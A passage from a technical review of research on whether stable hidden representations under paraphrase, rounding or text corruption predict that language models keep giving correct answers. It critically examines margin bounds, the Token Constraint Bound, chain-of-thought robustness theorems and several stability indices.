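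Rounding errors test the theory more cleanly than paraphrases do, because they move hidden states without changing the text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares runs of the same prompt in different number formats. In the small model TinyLlama, changing the format moved the final hidden state by 0.92 and the full list of 32,000 scores by 4.63, which is only about 0.026 per score. Prompts whose outputs diverged had a median margin of 0.0, compared with 2.69 for prompts whose outputs agreed. A criterion that accounts for direction correctly classified 88 to 89 percent of steps as flips or non-flips. Paraphrases usually cause much larger drifts than rounding does, so a large margin offers less protection against them.

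A model's output for a prompt can vary with the number of other prompts processed at the same time, again because of rounding. To reduce this variation, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained a model with a penalty for small margins, the gaps between its top two scores. On GSM8K, token flips fell by 35 percent and the rate of diverging outputs fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining flips occurred at the same small gaps as before (a median of 0.125). This is what the guarantee predicts if training made small gaps rarer but left the disturbances as large as they were.

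### Earlier layers and longer answers

Most stability indices, including Latent State Stability, use layers before the last one. To extend the guarantee to an earlier layer, we need a limit on how much the later layers can amplify a difference. If they never make two states more than L times as far apart, the safe distance at the earlier layer is

‖Δ‖ < m / (L‖w‖)

L is called a Lipschitz constant. Researchers usually bound it by multiplying the limits for the separate layers, and the product grows quickly. If each of twenty layers amplifies a difference by at most 1.2, the combined limit is 38. At 1.5 per layer, it is about 3,300. A safe distance of 1 at the final layer then shrinks to 0.026 or 0.0003 twenty layers earlier. These guarantees are valid but far too cautious, because a difference would have to point in the worst direction at every layer to grow that much. Standard attention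 has no finite L unless the hidden states are limited in size.

Indices that use only the final token have a more basic problem. Before the last layer, that token's hidden state alone does not determine the output, because later layers also use the hidden states of all the other tokens. Two wordings could have identical final-token states halfway through the layers and still produce different answers. A guarantee would have to cover every token, but paraphrases often have different numbers of tokens, so there is no obvious way to match the tokens of one to those of another.

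The guarantee also covers only one output token, and a written solution may have hundreds. If each of 200 tokens had an independent 0.5 percent chance of flipping, at least one would flip in 63 percent of solutions. After the first flip, the model is continuing a different text, so comparing hidden states at the same position no longer measures the effect of the paraphrase alone.

But a different text can lead to the same answer. One solution to Ana's problem may start with "Each notebook costs $5" and another with "3 × 5", and both should end at 15. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the written reasoning of several open models at fixed points, using seven kinds of intervention that ranged from benign to adversarial. The models generally recovered on problems in mathematics, science and logic. So a token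 flip is a poor proxy for an answer flip when the model reasons at length, and a guarantee against every token flip is stricter than necessary.

### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose another measure of how much movement a prediction can withstand. Their Token Constraint Bound (TCB) is based on the probabilities p₁, p₂, … that the model assigns to the possible next tokens. It estimates how far the final hidden state could move before the whole list of probabilities changes by more than a chosen tolerance ε:

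TCB = ε / ‖J‖

J is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each probability changes with each coordinate of the hidden state, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Liu and colleagues show that

‖J‖² = Σᵢ pᵢ² ‖uᵢ − μ‖²

where μ is the average of the output vectors, weighted by probability.

The TCB takes into account the positions of the output vectors, which cannot be determined from a token's probability alone. If the rivals' vectors lie close to the favourite's, a drift changes all their scores by similar amounts and the probabilities hardly move. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues held the probabilities fixed and moved the vectors of the ten strongest rivals towards the favourite's or away from it. The TCB rose and fell as expected for 90 percent of prompts. This mostly checks the formula, since no model had to produce an answer with the altered vectors.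 The margin guarantee also takes the vectors' positions into account, through the length of w.

The paper introduces the TCB as the largest movement a prediction can withstand before it changes significantly, and an illustration shows the top token flipping just outside that distance. The formula does not support this reading. With two possible tokens whose output vectors are 1 apart, it reduces to

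TCB = ε / (√2 · p(1 − p))

Liu and colleagues set ε to 1. For the earlier example with a margin of 1, p is 0.73 and the TCB is 3.6, yet a drift of 1.2 was enough to flip the answer. If the two tokens are exactly tied, the slightest push decides between them, but the TCB is still 2.8. A smaller ε would lower both values without bringing the tie to zero. (A tolerance of 1 is also very loose. A shift from 90–10 to 20–80 between two tokens is a change of only 0.99.)

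Liu and colleagues rely on comparisons between TCB values, so the absolute scale matters less to them, but the comparisons can also mislead. A tie among 100 tokens whose vectors are all 1 apart has a TCB of 14, compared with 3.6 for a clear favourite with one rival. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, showed the same pattern. Over 309 varied prompts, TCB had a correlation of 0.95 with how widely the model spread its probability over different tokens, and −0.40 with the margin. It rose with the margin (0.62) only on 360 prompts chosen for high confidence. On a mixed set of questions, a high TCB may simply mean that no token is a clear favourite.

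When the margin is large, the TCB grows exponentially with it, while the distance to a flip grows only in proportion to it. For two tokens 1 apart and a margin of 11.29, the flip distance is 11.29 and the TCB is about 56,600.

Liu and colleagues also used the TCB to improve prompts. They revised prompts for questions that the model answered unreliably, trying to raise both accuracy and the TCB, and tested them with a mixture of perturbations, including paraphrases, synonyms and reordered examples. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, accuracy rose from 40 to 70 percent and the drop in performance under perturbation shrank from 30 to 10 percent. The paper describes these figures as "illustrative of observed trends". The average margin also rose, from 1.5 to 4.0, so the experiment cannot show whether the TCB or something simpler explains the improvement. In a separate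 comparison, prompts chosen to make the correct answer as probable as possible had an average accuracy of 70 percent and a worst-case accuracy of 40 percent, while prompts chosen with the TCB had an average of 72 percent and a worst case of 65 percent.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a GSM8K problem in which Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims and makes $60 from 12 trees. The model correctly answered that he trimmed 20 branches per tree, with a TCB of 8.2. Adding the irrelevant fact that Felix works seven days a week cut accuracy to zero and raised the TCB to 47. With different instructions and no worked examples, the model was still wrong, and the TCB reached 49,450 with a margin of 11.29. They call this prediction confidently and stably wrong.

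On GSM8K, the TCB was typically computed just before the first digit of the final answer, after the model had written out its reasoning. By then the existing text largely determines the answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound, so a high TCB at that point does not show that the reasoning would survive a paraphrase.

### Does longer reasoning dampen a change of wording?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, treat the whole reasoning process as one repeated step. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. In their simplified version, the state after step k depends on the previous state and on the question x, which the model consults again at every step:

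hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x), starting from h₀ = 0

They assume that a step passes on at most a fraction γ of any difference between two previous states, with γ below 1, and adds at most C times the difference between the two questions. If a change of wording moves the question's vector by δ, their first theorem limits the resulting difference after K steps to

(A·γ^K + C·(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) · ‖δ‖

where A is the largest difference after one step, per unit of δ. As K grows, this approaches C/(1 − γ) times ‖δ‖. Wang and colleagues draw two conclusions, that more steps reduce the effect of a perturbation and that even infinitely many steps cannot remove it.

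The theorem does not support the claim that more steps help. The bound falls as K increases only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ). But both wordings start from the same blank state, so any difference after one step comes from the question, and A cannot be larger than C. With γ = 0.5 and C = 1, the difference after one step is at most ‖δ‖. Each further step halves the previous bound and adds another ‖δ‖, so the bound rises to 1.5‖δ‖, then 1.75‖δ‖, and approaches 2‖δ‖.

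The second conclusion is better supported. A model that computes h/2 + x at each step meets the assumptions and reaches these limits exactly, so no theorem based on those assumptions alone could prove that the effect disappears. The effect persists in this model because the reworded question is added again at every step. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, so the effect could vanish in other models that meet the same assumptions. Wang and colleagues also state that a model cannot recover from a perturbation larger than R(1 − γ)/C, where R is the largest difference in the output that leaves the answer unchanged. Above that size, the answer is no longer guaranteed to stay the same, but it still may, as with the drift of (3, 0).

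Their experiments suggest that longer reasoning helps. They gave four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters between 11 and 29 different instructions for the same questions, and measured how widely the answers varied. As the number of requested reasoning steps rose from 1 to 16, the variation fell and then levelled off. That fits both of their conclusions, but a simpler explanation is that extra steps help a model solve the problem and correct answers agree with one another. They also estimated γ from the data, and every value was below 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the estimate was 0.476 on MATH and 0.014 on GPQA, so γ is hardly a fixed property of the model.

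A second theorem concerns the size of the vectors, and the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect. Its summary table states that robustness falls as the norms (lengths) of the input vectors and hidden states rise, while a sentence in the introduction has sensitivity falling instead. The theorem settles the matter in favour of the table. For a simplified attention layer and unlimited steps, the tolerable perturbation is

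(1 − γ)·R / (η + β)

where η is the share of its input that the layer passes on unchanged. Both γ and β grow with the norm of the hidden states, and γ also grows with the norm of the input, so longer vectors mean a smaller tolerance. The slide that Wang and colleagues prepared for the conference agrees, and the sentence in the introduction looks like a slip.

The evidence for this relationship is modest. Variation in the answers correlated at 0.51 with the norm of the input vectors and at 0.23 with the norm of the hidden states. These figures pool four models that may differ in both typical norm and reliability, so they could reflect differences between models more than differences between questions. The theorem also measures perturbations in absolute units, without correcting for differences in scale as a comparison with the between-item distance would.

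### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

The discussion so far concerns only whether an answer changes, not whether it is right. Statisticians separate the two by splitting error into bias and variance. Suppose a model answers three wordings of Ana's problem with 15, 15 and 18, and the correct answer is 15. The average squared error is 3. The average answer is 16, so the squared bias is 1, and the variance around that average is 2. A model that answers 18 every time has zero variance but a squared error of 9.

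The same split works for answers that are simply right or wrong. If θ is again the share of wordings that a model gets right, its error rate on the question is

1 − θ = (1 − θ)² + θ(1 − θ)

The last term, the variance, is zero when the model is always right or always wrong, so removing it means pushing θ to one of those extremes. If a model answered every wording of a question with its most common answer to that question, a question with θ = 0.8 would become always right, but one with θ = 0.3 could become always wrong. Models do make such self-consistent errors, repeating the same wrong answer each time they are asked.

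*Hallucinations Live in Variance* builds on this split but reserves the word "hallucination" for the variance. Under its definition, a model that cites an invented book in reply to every wording of a question is incorrect, but is hallucinating only if it cites the book for some wordings and not others. Most people use the word for any false content that a model presents as fact, however often it does so. The paper's definition makes its title true by definition, and would let a developer report fewer hallucinations by making the same errors more consistent. The two authors work at SparseTech, a company with a patent pending, and the paper promotes their compression method as a way to reduce variance.

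Stability and correctness are separate, as the paper's own example shows. When asked in ten wordings to name the largest planet, the small model Qwen3-0.6B gave scattered answers, including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. After compression, it answered six times that the largest planet is the sun.

Its evidence that compression improves stability is weaker. In the main test, removing 32 percent of the parameters raised the share of paraphrases that received the most common answer from 23.8 to 55.9 percent. In a second test, with 50 questions of each type, that share barely rose on arithmetic (from 29.6 to 31.6 percent) and fell on facts (from 44.0 to 23.2 percent). The paper explains the fall as a collapse onto stable wrong answers, but a lower share means the answers became less stable. The paper advises readers to always report accuracy alongside stability, but its tables contain no accuracy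 figures. It also attributes the instability to inconsistent internal pathways without measuring any hidden states.

Hidden states can be perfectly stable in a useless model. Imagine one that maps every question to the same point. Its drift and spread are zero for every paraphrase, and it gives every question the same answer. Dividing by the between-item distance exposes this collapse, because that distance is zero as well and the ratio has no value. (An index that adds a tiny constant to the denominator would award a perfect score, so researchers who train models for stability need to check for collapse separately.)

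A partial collapse is harder to catch. Suppose a model's hidden states record who is buying what but lose the quantity. Every wording of "Ana buys three" and "Ana buys eight" then has the same hidden state, while problems about trains or water tanks have distant ones. The spread across wordings is zero and the between-item distance is large, so both of Ana's problems get an index of 1. The model gives both problems the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them.

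## Do stable representations predict correct answers to reworded questions?

Theory does not guarantee that a larger drift in hidden states is more likely to change an answer, so this has to be tested. The most direct test comes from Shi and colleagues, in the study that introduced Latent State Stability (LSS) and Knowledge Topology Stability (KTS). They predict that, among questions a model answers correctly in the original wording, those with more stable hidden states will stay correct more often when reworded. They call this the correctness–stability hypothesis.

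### Testing on versions left out of the score

Their dataset, EpiStableBench, is the collection of facts and mathematical problems described earlier, with four kinds of perturbation. They tested 16 open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, four from each of the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Gemma-3 and Llama families. Each model answered every version once, always choosing the highest-scoring token. Two large language models graded the factual answers, and three people settled disagreements. A program checked the mathematical answers.

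For each model, Shi and colleagues keep only the questions it answered correctly in the original wording. They set aside one kind of perturbation, such as translation, and compute LSS from the other three. They then compare the model's accuracy on translations of the most and least stable quarters of the questions, and repeat the procedure for each kind of perturbation. If Ana's notebook problem produces similar hidden states when paraphrased, reformatted and extended, the hypothesis predicts that the model will probably solve it in French too, even though the French version wasn't used to compute the score.

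As predicted, Qwen2.5-7B was right more often on held-out versions of high-LSS questions (83.8 percent) than of low-LSS questions (66.3 percent). When questions were grouped by KTS, the figures were 90.1 and 65.8 percent. Accuracy was also higher for the more stable group in the other models and for every kind of perturbation that Shi and colleagues report.

The KTS gap is larger but harder to interpret. KTS scores whole groups of questions, so the comparison is between kinds of fact, and a quarter of the 21 kinds is only about five. Questions about some kinds of fact may also be easier to answer in any wording.

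The LSS comparison may have a similar problem. Qwen2.5-7B has an average LSS of 0.62 on mathematical problems and 0.41 on factual questions. The paper does not say whether the quarters mix the two types. If they do, the most stable quarter will consist largely of mathematical problems.

The test also requires a correct answer only to each question's original wording, so the model may already have failed many questions in the least stable quarter in the versions used to compute LSS. Anyone who checked those answers would expect more failures, without measuring hidden states. Checking them would take little extra compute, since computing LSS already requires running the model on those versions, and a factual answer takes at most 24 more tokens.

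### A large gap and a small gain

Drift added only 1.2 AUROC points to Shi and colleagues' classifier for changed answers, which already had the type of fact as an input. This makes the gap of 17.5 percentage points look much less impressive. However, the classifier received only the drift left after alignment, which is about a fifth to a quarter of the original drift when measured as a distance.

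These results are compatible, partly because comparing only the most and least stable quarters makes stability look like a stronger predictor than it is. If accuracy rises in even steps from 66.3 percent in the least stable quarter to 83.8 percent in the most stable, stability alone would predict failures with an AUROC of about 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The model is right about two times out of three even in the least stable quarter, so a warning based on low stability would usually be a false alarm.

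Stability can also overlap with information a classifier already has. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 90 percent accuracy, and half are hard, with 60 percent. Hidden states are stable for four-fifths of the easy questions but only one-fifth of the hard ones, and within each group, accuracy is the same for stable and unstable questions. Overall accuracy is then 84 percent for stable questions and 66 percent for unstable ones, almost exactly the gap in Qwen2.5-7B. But a classifier that already had each question's difficulty as an input would gain nothing from the stability index. Shi and colleagues' classifier did gain something from the index, so the overlap in the real data is only partial.

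Another analysis in the paper's appendix comes closer to the held-out test. The classifier predicts failures on held-out versions from features of the model's output, and Shi and colleagues add the indices to these features. The table gives the AUROC.

| Predictor | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Output features | 0.599 | 0.715 |
| Output features and LSS | 0.610 | 0.717 |
| Output features and KTS | 0.615 | 0.726 |
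| Output features, LSS and KTS | 0.615 | 0.733 |

In the 7B model, LSS alone adds only 0.2 points. KTS adds more, but on its own it can help only by distinguishing between groups of questions, so a label for the type of question might help just as much. The paper calls the output features a "strong output baseline" but does not list them, so it is unclear whether they include agreement between answers.

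The alignment step may also discard useful information. Translation greatly reduced accuracy in several model families, and much of the shift it causes in representations is common to all questions. LSS excludes this common shift by design, even though it can flip answers that have small margins.

### Stable models are not always accurate models

The hypothesis is about questions within one model. The index does not identify the more reliable of two models. In two families, the largest model is more accurate than the next largest but less stable.

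| Model | Accuracy (%) | LSS | KTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.4 | 0.545 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1 | 0.480 | 0.855 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 70.9 | 0.606 | 0.895 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 75.5 | 0.532 | 0.868 |

Stability sometimes increases with model size. In the Llama family, LSS rises at every step from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and in the Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 families it rises at every step except the last. Across all 16 models, however, the published averages for accuracy and LSS have a rank correlation of −0.02, which indicates almost no relationship.

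The most extreme case is Gemma-3-1B, which solves 2 percent of the mathematical problems but has an LSS of 0.68 on them. That is higher than the LSS of any Qwen2.5 or OLMo-2 model, including Qwen2.5-32B, which solves 76 percent and has an LSS of 0.57. This is partly because Shi and colleagues record the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes any of its solution. A small model may represent a problem similarly in every wording and still be unable to solve it. On mathematics, LSS therefore measures how consistently a model represents the problem and provides little information about the reasoning that follows.

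Another 43 models show the same mismatch between LSS and accuracy. Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-34B are both right about 96 percent of the time, but their LSS values are 0.71 and 0.58. The ranking of models by LSS also changes considerably with the choice of layers and normalisation, so small differences in LSS between models mean little.

### Familiarity and difficulty

Within a model, stability and later accuracy could be linked because both depend on how familiar or easy a question is. A well-known fact probably appears in the training data in many wordings, which could make its hidden states more alike and the answer easier to recall. Similarly, a simple problem may be easy both to represent consistently and to solve. If familiarity or ease explains the link, making the hidden states more stable would not necessarily make the answers better.

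Shi and colleagues do not control for the familiarity or difficulty of individual questions. Their classifier includes the type of fact, which removes average differences between types, but questions of the same type can still differ in familiarity. For example, "native language" can include both a famous author and an obscure one. Keeping only questions that the model first answered correctly helps a little, but some of those answers can be correct by only a narrow margin.

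Research on other internal predictors gives good reason to worry about question difficulty. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares classifiers that predict whether a model will answer correctly, using either the model's own hidden states or those of a different model given the same question. In mathematics, the other model's states worked just as well for every model tested. On factual questions, they worked just as well for two of the three models. Much of what the classifiers detect must therefore be a property of the question. On factual questions that only some of the models answered correctly, a model's own states had a modest advantage, but in mathematics they had none.

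The same swap would be a good test of LSS. If stability in Llama predicted Qwen's failures as well as stability in Qwen does, the index would mostly measure how hard the questions are. Shi and colleagues have the data for this comparison but do not report the result.

Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) makes this comparison using the gap between a model's top two scores, either averaged over each full solution or measured across it in related ways.

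When a correct and an incorrect solution came from different questions, the correct one had the larger gap 80 percent of the time. This fell to 58 percent, not far above chance, when both came from the same question. Nearly all pairs in a typical test set come from different questions, so the usual AUROC, here 0.799, doesn't show how poorly the gap separates correct from incorrect solutions to the same question.

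Hidden states can contain information about correctness beyond a question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states could separate a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question, although they added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty.

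*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that difficulty can reverse the link between consistency and correctness in AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. On easy tasks, most of the models tested were right more often when they took similar steps on every run. On hard tasks, 52 of the 61 consistent cases received a failing grade. The study compared repeated runs, not paraphrases, but a stability index could fail in the same way on hard questions.

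### Confidence as a rival predictor

A model's confidence in its original answer takes less computation to measure than LSS, since it requires only one wording of the question. *ProSA* (2024) found that models were less sensitive to the prompt on questions they answered with higher token probabilities. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on small edits to French text and found that changes from right to wrong were concentrated in the quarter of examples with the smallest original margins. An internal index therefore has to improve on predictions made from the margin alone.

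In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models an average of 20 reworked versions of each problem, including paraphrases, changes of format and versions written for a particular profession. Of the models' correct answers, 38.1 percent became wrong when the original solution had an average token probability below 0.85, and 18.5 percent became wrong when it was at least 0.95. Stable representations could therefore help predict failures that token probability misses.

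Some of those remaining failures may come from flaws in the new versions. The transformations include "content removal" and "added ambiguity", and only language models checked that the answer stayed the same. Average token probability is also a rough measure of confidence, because a long solution can contain hundreds of predictable tokens and one doubtful step. A stability index therefore can't be expected to explain all of the 18.5 percent.

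### A follow-up with controls for confidence

A month after EpiStableBench, much the same team addressed several of these objections in models that answer questions about images. In *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 19,452 multiple-choice questions about species and landmarks. The perturbations were paraphrases, translations, reordered answer options, and closer or more distant photographs of the same subject. To make sure the facts were familiar, they kept only the questions that models from all four families could answer from text alone, about one in ten of the 205,194 candidates. Familiarity can still vary among the facts that passed.

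They also replaced LSS with an index that takes the direction of drift into account. Their margin retention score (MRS) estimates how much a drift reduces the lead of the original answer, as a share of its original margin. For one rival and one layer, in the notation used earlier, it is

MRS = 1 / (1 + max(0, −w·Δ) / m)

The full version uses the rival that gains most relative to its margin, averages over three layers and treats any margin below 0.5 as 0.5. In the earlier example, w = (0, 1) and the margin is 1. Ana's notebook problem drifted by (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which leaves the margin unchanged, so both paraphrases score 1. Ben's pencil problem drifted by (0, 1.2) and (0, −1.2). Its first paraphrase scores 1, but its second, which flips the answer, scores 0.45. The distance-based index had ranked Ben's problem as more stable than Ana's.

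Because MRS divides by the margin, confident answers tend to score higher automatically, so tests of MRS must control for confidence. Shi and colleagues repeated the held-out test on four models, using only questions for which the model recognised the subject in every photograph. The accuracy gap between the top and bottom quarters by MRS was 19.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-VL-7B, 10.7 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 5.2 for Qwen3.5-9B and 2.6 for InternVL3.5-38B. For the first three, MRS still predicted accuracy after they controlled for confidence in the original answer, with odds ratios of 1.65, 1.38 and 1.17, where 1 would mean no relationship. They do not report this odds ratio for InternVL3.5-38B.

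This is the best evidence that an internal index can help predict failures even after accounting for confidence. But the perturbations are of mixed types, and the effect is smallest in the two most accurate models, partly because they make fewer errors. The paper does not report what size of increase in MRS the odds ratios correspond to, so their practical size is hard to judge. It also does not compare MRS with agreement between the model's answers to the other versions of the question.

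Shi and colleagues' most impressive results are for detecting answer flips, which they warn is not the same as predicting them. A classifier that used the original margin, the model, the kind of perturbation and the question template detected flips with an AUROC of 83.5 percent. Adding the length of the drift raised this to 86.8 percent (an appendix gives 85.4), and adding MRS raised it to 90.1. When they computed MRS with directions taken from another question, the AUROC was 87.3, so it matters that the directions come from the same question. These scores use the hidden state for the version whose answer may have flipped, and anyone who has that hidden state can let the model finish and read the answer.

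Theory does not settle how much of the drift caused by rewording points towards a rival answer, but the same analysis provides some evidence. Under paraphrases and changes of photograph, 2.2 percent of the squared drift lay in the directions that affect the scores of the four answer options. Random drift would put about 0.1 percent there, since these are at most four directions among 4,096 or more. The drift is therefore far from random, but nearly all of it has no direct effect on the choice between the options, so an index based on its total length mostly measures movement that, to a first approximation, cannot change the answer.

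MRS also correlates better with accuracy across models, with a rank correlation of about 0.55 in the 15 models, compared with −0.02 for LSS in the text-only study. However, the two studies used different models and questions, and MRS is closer to a measure of behaviour because it includes the margin.

### Are harmful paraphrases further away?

If drift causes errors, paraphrases that produce wrong answers should lie further from the original question than harmless ones do. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) could test this in *Hallucination-R1* because they had trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model, Qwen2.5-3B, to a wrong answer. They compared harmful and harmless paraphrases of questions that Qwen2.5-3B had originally answered correctly.

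The two groups overlapped heavily in length and grammatical complexity, so harmful paraphrases are not just longer or more convoluted. Yu and colleagues embedded the text using the final token's hidden state at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B's 36 layers. They measured the distance between the original and the paraphrase twice, once for the question alone and once for the question followed by the model's answer.

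With the answers included, harmful paraphrases lay further from the original, but this is close to inevitable because the wrong answer itself adds distance. In one example, the correct answer is "Greek" and a paraphrase leads the model to answer "English". The original text then ends in "Greek" and the paraphrased text ends in "English", whereas a harmless paraphrase normally ends in the same answer as the original. The result therefore cannot show that harmful paraphrases had moved the hidden state unusually far before the model answered.

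Yu and colleagues report no clear separation between harmful and harmless paraphrases in the distance between the questions alone, which is the relevant measure here. They find that adding the answers tends to increase the distance for harmful paraphrases and to reduce it, or leave it about the same, for harmless ones, but this again reflects the answers. A fairer test would take several paraphrases of one question, measure each one's drift before the model answers, and check whether those that drift furthest are the ones the model answers incorrectly. Familiarity and difficulty would then be the same for every paraphrase.

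## Where wording differences grow inside the network, and what undoing them shows

Yu and colleagues measured drift at one layer, halfway through the network. A single measurement can't show where a difference in wording began to matter or whether it caused the wrong answer. To investigate this, researchers use the logit lens, which tracks the model's leading answer from layer to layer, and activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another to see whether the answer changes.

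### A provisional answer at every layer

The logit lens takes the step that turns the final layer's hidden state into token scores and applies it to the hidden state h at an earlier layer l:

p⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(W·h⁽ˡ⁾)

W is the table of all the output vectors, so W·h⁽ˡ⁾ gives one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing. For Ana's notebooks, the top token might be "the" at layer 10, "5" at layer 20 and "15" from layer 26 onwards. Comparing these predictions for two wordings shows the layer at which their top tokens first differ.

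The early readings are often meaningless. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the lens is informative in roughly the final third of a network, because earlier states are not yet in the format that the output vectors are suited to. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports even worse results for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two older open models for which the lens gave no plausible predictions. That paper's remedy, the tuned lens, uses a separate linear map for each layer, trained to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output.

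Even with the better lens, the layer at which a prediction settles is only weakly related to whether it is right. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) tested this relationship in five models. Wrong answers tended to settle later, with 97 percent of the correlations positive but 80 percent below 0.3.

### Counting the layers where a difference grows

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, applied the logit lens to 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. The second version changes the names in 341 pairs and the number formats in the other 336 ("5 dollars" for "$5", or "60 percent" for "60%"). They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted an answer flip only when a model solved the original and failed the second version.

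| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, new names (%) | 27.3 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| Flips, new number formats (%) | 63.1 | 43.8 | 39.6 |
| Flips, all pairs (%) | 45.1 | 33.5 | 28.8 |

These rates are surprisingly high. They are shares of all pairs, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1 percent of the original problems in the number set. But Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured a slightly later version of the model at 59.6 percent accuracy on GSM8K. They measured Llama-3-8B at 78.4 percent and found that it kept 87 to 90 percent of its correct answers when the questions contained inserted, swapped or mistyped letters. At that accuracy, Han and colleagues' figure would mean that changing "$5" to "5 dollars" made Llama lose more than half of its correct answers, far more than it lost to typos.

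Prompt differences and scoring may each explain part of this. For example, if a prompt contains "5 dollars", the model may be more likely to end its solution with "15 dollars", which a scoring program that checks for a bare number could reject.

Han and colleagues then looked for the first divergence layer, the earliest layer at which the lens gives different top tokens for the two versions. On average, this layer came earlier in flipped pairs than in the rest, at 9.1 versus 11.6 in Mistral, 13.0 versus 14.7 in Llama, and 17.2 versus 19.5 in Qwen. Both Mistral averages fall early in its 32 layers, where the logit lens is least reliable.

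Their main measure is the Cascading Amplification Index (CAI), the share of the later layers at which the difference between the two predictions grows. They measure the difference Δ at each layer with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and rises as they move apart. If l₀ is the first divergence layer and L is the last layer,

CAI = (number of steps from l₀ to L at which Δ increases) / (L − l₀)

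Suppose a model has eight layers and the top tokens for Ana's two wordings first differ at layer 3. From layer 3 to layer 8, Δ is 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.28. It increases at three of the five steps, so the CAI is 0.6. But the sequence 0.020, 0.021, 0.020, 0.021, 0.022, 0.021 also has a CAI of 0.6, even though Δ barely grows, because the index counts increases regardless of their size.

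The average CAI was higher for flipped pairs than for the others in all three models: 0.616 against 0.545 in Mistral, 0.548 against 0.511 in Llama and 0.500 against 0.472 in Qwen. The gaps are small. Mistral's, the largest, amounts to about one and a half of the roughly 22 layers after the first divergence. A difference that rose and fell at random would have a CAI of about 0.5, so even Qwen's flipped pairs show no general tendency to amplify differences.

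The size of the divergence separates the groups better. In Mistral, it was 1.7 times as large for flipped pairs as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the final layer. Part of the final-layer difference follows from the definition of a flip, because Han and colleagues focus on the token where the model gives its answer, and the two prompts in a flipped pair get different answers. The CAI also includes the last layers, so it is closer to a way of detecting flips than of predicting them.

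It is also not a strong detector. The table gives the AUROC for the CAI, for the first divergence layer and, in the bottom row, for a rule based only on whether the names or number formats changed.

| Predictor | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 0.679 | 0.593 | 0.560 |
| First divergence layer | 0.579 | 0.540 | 0.605 |
| Type of change alone | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

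The bottom row is calculated from the published flip rates. In Mistral, number formats account for 69.5 percent of the flipped pairs but only 33.3 percent of the others, so the rule has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.695 − 0.333)/2, or 0.68. In every model, the rule does at least as well as either internal measure. The CAI may still help predict flips within each type of change, but the pooled figures can't show whether it does. Perhaps number formats simply produce both more flips and more internal divergence.

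### Divergence that fades and divergence that builds up

Labiosa and colleagues measured how far the hidden states themselves move. Their meaning-preserving perturbations are corrupted text, not paraphrases: typos, errors like those made by scanning software (OCR noise), stray spaces, random capitals, speech-like spellings, and homophones such as "their" for "there". At each layer, they average the hidden states over all the tokens in a question and compute

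divergence = 1 − cos(average for clean text, average for corrupted text)

Labiosa and colleagues found two patterns. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence is largest in the first layers, and 21 to 60 percent of it disappears by the final layer. They call this "spike-and-suppress". In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence starts small and grows with depth, which they call "late-accumulation". Almost none of the initial divergence disappears in these three models, except with homophones, where it falls by 35 to 40 percent.

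The pattern seems to depend more on the model than on the task. In the two models checked, the curves for grade-school mathematics, academic multiple-choice questions and a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks had almost the same shape, with correlations above 0.95.

The late build-up is also stronger in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the ratio of average divergence in the deepest third of the layers to that in the shallowest third was 1.6 at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.9 at 7 billion and 4.1 at 14 billion. Larger Qwen2.5 models are also more accurate, at least on Shi and colleagues' questions, so late build-up is not simply a sign of a weak model.

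A comparison between Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5 supports this. When letters were inserted, swapped or mistyped, Llama's hidden states moved more than Phi's, with a final-layer divergence of 0.066 to 0.105 compared with 0.016 to 0.023. Yet Llama was more robust, keeping 87 to 90 percent of its correct answers while Phi kept only 60 to 72 percent.

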